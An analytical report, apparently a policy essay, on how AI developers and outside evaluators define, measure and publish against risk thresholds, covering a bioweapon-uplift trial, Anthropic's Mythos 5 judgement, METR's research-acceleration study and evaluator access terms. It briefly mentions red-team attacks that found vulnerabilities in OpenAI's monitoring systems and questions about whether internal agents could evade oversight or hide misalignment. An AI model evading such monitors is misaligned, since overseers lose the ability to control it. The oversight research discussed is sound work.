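| AI at least doubles that chance | The same | Undecided |
| AI gives any increase in success at a typical task | 1.42 times as likely; 85.5% probability of some increase | Uplift likely but not established |
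| AI helps novices get further, even if they don't finish | AI group ahead at 21 of 22 steps; 81–96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task | Uplift likely |

The word "meaningful" in OpenAI's High threshold for biology could have any of these meanings. Otherwise, the trial came close to the comparison the threshold calls for, at least for laboratory work, because a group with the internet but no chatbots is a fair approximation of the threshold's 2021 baseline.

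The result also depends on which participants the analysis includes. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Someone worried about a determined attacker might prefer the figures for people who kept going, but finding out what happens when novices in general get access to AI requires including those who dropped out.

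Other uncertainties in the trial are about measurement. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They later calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference. The result for the core tasks also depends on the statistical method. In the raw counts, the AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, while the combined model estimated 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A larger trial could bring these estimates closer together.

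A pass mark can also change within a trial. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original, because of practical limits on the materials they had supplied. They did this before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

The result is also about average novices using mid-2025 models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Testing a threshold based on what the most capable novice could achieve with expert prompting would need a different experiment.

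### Mythos 5 and the word "substitute"

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some of them lifted and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also concludes that the model does not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

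CB-2 depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, not on how much it helps them. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing a novel biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success, but that alone would not mean the model met CB-2.

Two other parts of the definition make it harder to meet. First, the model must enable a team to complete the "end-to-end" process of designing and deploying a weapon. Anthropic could therefore accept that the model might now replace world-class experts in a few areas and still place it below the threshold. Second, the people it replaces must be among a small number of world-leading specialists. Several expert testers said the model had done work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do, but such a consultant need not be one of the world's best.

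According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold previously covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic changed the wording shortly before it judged Mythos 5. An evaluator applying the old wording to the June findings could have made a strong case that the model crossed the threshold, provided it met the other conditions on weapon type and scale of harm.

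One argument for the newer wording is that a model that replaces rare experts could give dangerous abilities to groups that never had them, while a model that only assists experts helps groups that were already closest to success. But assistance can add more risk, so a threshold based on substitution could miss the more dangerous model. In an invented example, ten expert teams each have a 2% chance of making a weapon, and a model that assists them raises it to 6%. The expected number of successes rises by 0.4. If another model instead allows 20 teams without a specialist to try, each with a 1% chance, the expected number rises by only 0.2.

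Anthropic has also used "uplift" in different ways. In the Fable 5 launch post, it used the word for help in causing serious harm that people could not have got from other sources. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card distinguishes uplift for people who otherwise lack the ability to make these weapons from faster work by those who already have expertise. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic applies "uplift" to well-resourced actors and expects the model to speed up expert teams. A reader comparing the cards could mistake a change in how the word is used for a change in the models.

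Anthropic's judgement also involved difficult measurement, and the company called it much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

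With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if all the teams were equally good. They could still do so fairly often if the specialists kept a modest advantage. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

However, testers found that the model rarely produced truly novel ideas and sometimes carried out plans whose flaws it had already detected. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release. Larger exercises and laboratory work could reduce these uncertainties, but they would not show whether speeding up experts should count.

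### Who checked the Mythos 5 judgement

Outsiders supplied much of the evidence. Biological defence specialists working with the consultancy Deloitte probed the model, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two tests of the model's ability to predict or design biological sequences. Independent experts graded some of the exercises. But Anthropic's responsible scaling officer makes the final decision on what the evidence means for the company's risk assessment.

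METR also tested Mythos 5 before release, but the system card cites METR's work only for AI research. METR's May review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report likewise examined the section on automated research. The next report, from August, repeated the finding that models might provide significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

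A successor, Mythos 5.1, did receive some outside scrutiny. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for this and objected that most of it depended on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. This criticism is about the measurement, so Anthropic could respond by recruiting more experts without changing what it asks them to assess.

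Anthropic judged the model underlying Fable 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but it still released Fable 5 with new filters that restrict access to advanced biology research.

### Reporting results so that readers can apply another definition

Evaluators cannot anticipate every definition, but they can publish results in enough detail for readers to apply their own. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a count of honest successes, honest failures and cheating runs at each task length would let readers apply any of METR's three rules or devise another. METR's three totals are much more informative than its standard figure alone. In its playbook, OpenAI similarly asks evaluators to explain which successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision.

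Partial results are useful for the same reason. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps as well as final success, so a reader who fears that a novice might hand unfinished work to someone more skilled can see how far participants got.

Readers also need to know what question the evaluator was trying to answer. ISED recommends that evaluators explain what they meant to measure, why their method suits it, and whether the result concerns a typical user or, for example, somebody who rephrases a forbidden request hundreds of times. In its September 2026 summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR similarly named the two claims it had tried to assess. It also said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific Anthropic threshold, so the result does not show compliance with one.

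Detailed results from weapons tests can be too dangerous to publish. ISED suggests giving the public a general description and sharing more with trusted bodies such as government institutes. An institute that received the testers' individual ratings of Mythos 5 could judge them against both definitions, "significantly help" and "functionally substitute", and publish only the two verdicts.

Publishing many results makes it easier for people to pick the one they like. Hong and colleagues limited this problem by registering their main outcome before the work began and labelling the combined estimate as a later analysis. An evaluator testing a model against a developer's threshold can also state the main definition in advance, but the developer may change the threshold between models. The evaluator could then report the first result after the change under both the old and new wording, so readers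 can tell whether the model or the definition changed the result.

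## METR's test of Anthropic's threshold for AI research speed

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusually deep access for an outside evaluator, and it was gathering evidence on a capability threshold that Anthropic had defined for this speedup. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is roughly where the threshold lies. Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it did not base this on evidence from its current models.

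### From automating a researcher to doubling the pace

The threshold addresses the risk that capabilities will jump suddenly if AI speeds up AI research. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the March 2025 version, under which Anthropic would add security protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or accelerate scaling too much.

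An evaluator could test for automation by giving a model the tasks of a junior researcher. But acceleration concerns the speed of the whole company, which also depends on its staff, its computers and the other models it uses, so an evaluator cannot measure it by testing one model alone.

Ajeya Cotra of METR calls the acceleration condition the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, a phrase that contains no number. By 2026 the number was two. Zinner describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts it as AI speeding up research enough for Anthropic to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones.)

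A factor of two is much easier to check than the word "dramatic". But anyone checking it has to choose a scale for capability and an earlier period for comparison, and then decide how much of the change came from AI. Anthropic revised the threshold twice in 2026.

### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about risk several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw the unredacted report and agreed. METR's *Featured Research* also lists a March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

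METR's May 2026 review was far more critical. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in its own research that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

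METR had more information than the public did. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

One of METR's objections, which proved important for the threshold, was that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company's models might double the rate of progress by helping every researcher without replacing any, and a test for automation would not detect this. METR recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys and report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

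Outsiders had complained about the same gap before. In November 2025, *wunan's shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quoted a critic of an Anthropic system card. The critic said Anthropic gave very little evidence to rule out dramatic acceleration soon, even though it reported that its tests of AI research ability were nearly saturated and that its heaviest users estimated a median uplift of two times. The critic suspected that the self-reported figures were inflated. The complaint holds even if they were, because saturated tests and doubtful surveys cannot show that a company is safely below a threshold.

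METR again reviewed a risk report in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his headline that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. These judgments are consistent, because a reviewer who has seen other evidence can think a conclusion is correct and the published argument for it is poor. But outside readers who believe the conclusion are then relying on METR's opinion rather than Anthropic's argument.

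### Anthropic's estimates before METR reported

Anthropic published its own estimates of the speed-up in the second half of 2026. Rodriguez quotes its August risk report as stating that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and that Anthropic did not believe its models had reached the threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, put the speed-up at at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, put it at about 1.7 times.

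The Opus 5.5 figure of "at least 1.5" is weaker evidence than it looks for being below the threshold, because it is a lower bound and the true value could be 2.1. To show that it had not doubled its pace, Anthropic needed an upper bound or some other reason for thinking so. Even so, in a filing for its stock market listing in early November, it maintained that it had not identified any current model as past the threshold and was still evaluating the data. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration at once and might not recognise one in time in future.

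### What METR examined

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it, among other things:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount agents had spent on them;
- records of training compute and of improvements in the efficiency of algorithms;
- headcounts, and attributions of progress to particular staff;
- counts of code written, and spending on running AI agents;
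- internal surveys of how much AI helped each team;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a broad range of topics agreed beforehand.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring acceleration met often with METR's team and analysed data for it. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive to share, and some subjects were left out of the interviews for the same reason.

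The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into a single number. METR plotted each Anthropic model's score against time and reported that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them between July and October. An evaluator using the same index with access only to public models would therefore have placed Anthropic further below a doubling.

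Most of METR's team came to believe that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They based this estimate on their judgement of all the evidence METR saw, and its range is wider than the statistical interval for the index alone.

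### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but it thought this number was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez names hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible early causes, but none of them explains well why the faster pace lasted. The slope also changed at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause.

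The interviews suggested that AI was mostly assisting researchers. METR heard of some early signs of fully autonomous contributions, which it expected to play a larger role soon. This was close to the situation METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and because an individual's productivity differs from the pace of a company.

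AI can speed up each employee's work much more than it speeds up the company's overall progress. Suppose half the time a research project takes is human work and half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human work 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the experiments, the project takes 54% of its former time, so progress is only about 1.85 times as fast.

An earlier dispute concerned this distinction. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what Anthropic had meant by a fourfold gain. On one straightforward reading, AI would be as useful to the company as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The piece called this very unlikely. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers found a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR gave reasons to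 be sceptical even of that.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. The conclusions did depend on redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, includes METR's statement that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts to the roughly 100-page report included the detailed list of data METR had used, most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and the analysis of bottlenecks.

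The bottleneck analysis bears on whether the speed-up will grow. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and readers cannot tell which facts caused the changes.

METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that the report did not provide the transparency about evidence that Cotra had asked of evaluators. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different estimates if they had seen it. This makes the case for publishing it stronger than if the evidence had been clear.

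Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for withholding the techniques themselves, but it seems to apply less clearly to a summary of staff opinions or the reasons for the 80% estimate, unless those would reveal the techniques too.

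### Whether Anthropic had crossed the line

Cotra, a well-informed METR employee who had not worked on the investigation, wrote publicly that "It looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed." This was her own view, and she cited her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. METR's summary of the report gives a rate of progress, the share due to AI and a judgement about future risk, but no conclusion about whether Anthropic's threshold has been crossed.

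The estimates themselves are close together.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Speed-up over the earlier pace | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 | Not met |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Not met |
| Before METR's report | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Not met |
| 5 November | METR, benchmark index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | No verdict |
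| 5 November | METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | No verdict |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | None reported | Not met by this model, with uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic's stock market filing | None reported | Met, on expected models and overall progress |

The two organisations hardly disagreed about speed. Anthropic's figure of 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval of 1.3 to 3, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But the threshold of two falls in the middle of that interval, so the measurement could not show whether Anthropic was above or below it. The answer depended on whether Anthropic had to prove that it was below the threshold or someone else had to prove that it was above.

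It makes more difference whether the threshold counts the whole speed-up or only the part caused by AI. On METR's central estimate, the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI accounted for 80% of the rise. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8. For AI alone to double it, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 at the same 80% share. A reader who counts only AI's part could therefore accept METR's findings and conclude that Anthropic was slightly short of the threshold, while a reader who counts the whole speed-up would conclude that Anthropic had reached it. The uncertainty in the 80% figure is easily large enough to reverse the first conclusion.

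The baseline may also be too low, as METR acknowledged, because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 25% faster than the one METR measured, a speed-up of 2 would fall to 1.6. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, which could mean that the company was catching up or that it had tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks.

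The philosopher Toby Ord made what Rodriguez considers the strongest objection to METR's figure. Anthropic trained Mythos in a much larger run than its earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic had left unredacted. That may well be true, but then the best answer to Ord is in material he cannot read. METR also tried other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and leaving out particular models, and nearly every version still gave a figure of about two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who expected public data to cast doubt on the result, said the data had convinced him instead.

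Ord's objection is partly about duration, since a single jump and a lasting change of slope can look alike over one year. An annual average can also hide a rising trend. If Anthropic had moved at 1.5 times its old pace for six months and at 2.3 times for the next six, the average would be 1.9. Its pace would have been more than double since the spring, even though the average was still below double. METR cited evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further as a reason its estimate might be too low.

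All these figures are for tasks that software or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that messier work may not have sped up as much. The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between indexes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He thinks Anthropic's is the better one to watch because coding skill matters more for starting a feedback loop in research.

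### Anthropic's answer

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy and its new steps on safety and security. The company had said in its filing earlier that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted by Zinner, and explicitly not on current models.

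The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that it did not consider this model past the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. This disagreement over what the threshold applies to affected the verdict more than any other in the case, because Anthropic went from "not met" to "met" without reporting a new measurement of its research speed.

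Anthropic deserves some credit for counting its expected models rather than waiting for a finished model that clearly passed, by which time the acceleration would have been under way for longer. It had also invited METR in and given it data that could embarrass the company shortly before its stock market listing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the amendment of 10 November also set a share price that could value Anthropic at about $1.02 trillion. A company selling shares has its own reasons to disclose known risks, so METR's report may not have been the only reason for the announcement, and Anthropic did not credit METR in the passage Zinner quotes.

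Anthropic's only stated response at the time was that it was evaluating the implications. According to Rodriguez, it had planned that by this point its models would be much harder to steal, even for the best-resourced attackers, and that it would monitor everything happening inside its own AI development. In the earlier filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a policy change to keep humans in control of that work.

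### Who had the authority to decide

METR could measure the pace and publish its conclusions about risk, but only Anthropic could declare the threshold met. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy gives the chief scientist, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to block big advances in capability. All four are part of Anthropic's governance. He also notes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it rests mainly on trust. In his commentary on METR's report, Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would at least let somebody else see the unredacted evidence.

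Anthropic also interprets the provisions that determine what follows from the finding. Its rule on full external review and its promises to delay development both refer to a model past this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met but maintained that Mythos 5.2 had not met it. If Anthropic reads the provisions literally, they may not apply yet.

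## Whether access, publication terms and money let evaluators reject a definition

METR measured Anthropic's research speed without judging Anthropic's threshold for it. An evaluator that disagrees with a developer's definition can go further by criticising it in print, using its own definition to test the model, or declining the work.

Criticising a definition is the easiest way to reject it, because a critic may need nothing from the developer. Testing against another definition usually requires access that the developer did not plan to give. If Anthropic wants to know whether a model can replace rare weapons specialists, and an evaluator wants to know how much it speeds them up, the evaluator may need different experiments and a version of the model without its safeguards. An evaluator that turns the work down loses its access, and the developer can offer the job to somebody else. The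 field has only a few dozen organisations, but the developer needs just one that will accept its terms.

What an evaluator risks with each option depends on who sets the scope of the work, who can stop or redact the report, and who pays the evaluator or decides whether it can come back.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan for slowing AI development. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that he wanted the evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him promising "employee-like access" to internal systems. Within days, OpenAI added that assessors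 should have "editorial independence".

These promises cover what evaluators can see and publish. A company could keep them and still choose the question the evaluator answers.

The negotiations that followed were largely about publication. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control, because they feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposed precaution was to have company staff watch the embedded teams at work. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule had covered whole organisations and not just individual staff, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text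 of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

### Who sets the scope

METR published a list of questions on 14 October. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes working with developers on three subjects: what a company's internal incidents show about the alignment of its models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems; whether the company's internal agents could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. The third overlaps with Anthropic's threshold for research speed, but METR wrote the questions itself. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

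The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. The six work apart from the rest of METR, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

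METR can publish its views on the level of risk, on incidents and on the company's practices, so it can say that a threshold is in the wrong place. Anthropic also told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, evaluation criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. Of all the terms, control of "evaluation criteria" comes closest to a right to choose the definition. On a generous reading, METR could judge a model by the old wording of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, "significantly help", and publish the result. Anthropic would still decide whether the model had reached the current threshold.

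So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrowly scoped work and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights, plus employee-like access.

SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is assigned the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is one of the few groups with the knowledge to argue that Anthropic's threshold should cover a model that only speeds up experts, but it would need Anthropic's permission to publish that argument. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report, however, and Anthropic presents prior approval as a stage for newer partners, while reviewers learn how its models operate and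 the two sides build a working relationship.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each engagement begins with a scope that both sides have agreed on, and Apollo's scope is its four claims.

METR got less than it had asked for. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI instead gave it the company's largest training run to examine. An evaluator who studies incidents can check whether the company's definitions would have caught behaviour that has already gone wrong. One training run may contain no such behaviour, although the largest is a sensible place to look. METR and OpenAI have "preliminarily agreed" on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems but have not settled its scope. METR had some experience to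 bring to that negotiation, because one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had just spent three weeks attacking those systems. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend a second one of about eight weeks in early 2027. Only the second would give Transluce information on how evaluation results affect release decisions, which matters for definitions because it would show what score stops a release.

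OpenAI also limits whom the evaluators can talk to. Apollo may speak with employees OpenAI has approved, and UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees may also be the only people who know why a company worded a threshold as it did.

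OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says they are getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for assessing the key safety claims. This may well be true, but the access she describes is to evidence about claims that OpenAI has agreed to have tested, a limit that Altman's promise did not include. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the pilot supports its commitments under the White House Accord, which did not specify how independent reviews should work. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

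### Who can stop or redact a report

Evaluators had weaker publication rights before the autumn of 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Reuters has seen a contract between a developer and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer with that power can block publication of confidential facts that support a conclusion without objecting to the conclusion itself.

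METR's October terms with Anthropic are better. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text, so Anthropic may have to defend its redactions.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are less favourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

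Suppose an OpenAI researcher told Apollo that the company had narrowed a definition because a model was about to meet it. Apollo could not publish this based on that conversation alone. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was. The rule does have a legitimate use, because employees can be wrong about their company's motives, and repeating a mistaken remark would be unfair to OpenAI and embarrassing for Apollo.

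Redactions hurt an evaluator who rejects a definition more than one who applies it. Readers can compare the verdict "below the threshold" with the developer's published threshold even if some of the evidence is missing. An evaluator who argues that the threshold is in the wrong place has to persuade readers, and the persuasive facts may be the ones the company treats as secret. For example, an expert team might have finished part of a weapons design in a third of the usual time. If Anthropic removed that figure as hazardous, readers would have to weigh the company's published reasoning against the evaluator's unsupported opinion.

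Redactions of this kind removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the study began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. The study therefore does not show how Anthropic will use its powers under the October terms.

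### What the evaluators' own conditions protect

The AI Evaluator Forum published evaluators' own conditions in an open letter on 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge. The letter, which had more than 200 signatories by October, sets five conditions. First, evaluators should be independent of the companies and have full editorial control. Second, companies should embed several organisations with different expertise. Third, evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and companies should let them communicate freely with the board. Fourth, evaluators should be protected from retaliation. Fifth, they should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

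| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | The open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved staff; Apollo can suggest names | Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff |
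| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties |
| Control of publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Independent conclusions; redactions can cover supporting evidence | Full editorial control; time-limited redactions on listed grounds |
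| Objecting to redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain their effect on its conclusions | No specific rule, but evaluators disclose the terms of their access |
| Who chooses the risk definition | Not stated, though Anthropic says evaluators control their criteria | Apollo drafted the claims and OpenAI agreed to them | Not stated |

The letter does not give evaluators the right to choose the risk definition. Its signatories want companies not to punish evaluators for "choosing reasonable evaluation methods", discovering information, or reaching unflattering conclusions. They want evaluators to cover "a range of priority risk areas" but do not say who decides which risks have priority. They also ask for access "for the purposes of their evaluations", which would be a very broad right if evaluators set those purposes and a much narrower one if companies did.

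The letter gives evaluators some indirect protection. An evaluator with full editorial control can write that a threshold is too high, and a company that retaliated would breach the letter's condition on unflattering conclusions. But the evaluator might not have the means to show what testing against a better threshold would have found.

The signatories may have left definitions out because they would not have agreed on one. They include Geoffrey Hinton, well known for warning about AI catastrophe, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. They would not have had to agree on a definition to add a clause letting each evaluator choose its own and publish the result alongside the result under the company's definition.

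The letter offers AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of terms companies could adopt. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have been early users. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several clauses from AEF-1. One requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist covers whether any staff on an evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. These clauses protect the evaluator's independence as an organisation, but an evaluator could satisfy all of them while applying a threshold that the developer wrote, without ever asking whether the threshold made sense.

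### The dismissals at OpenAI

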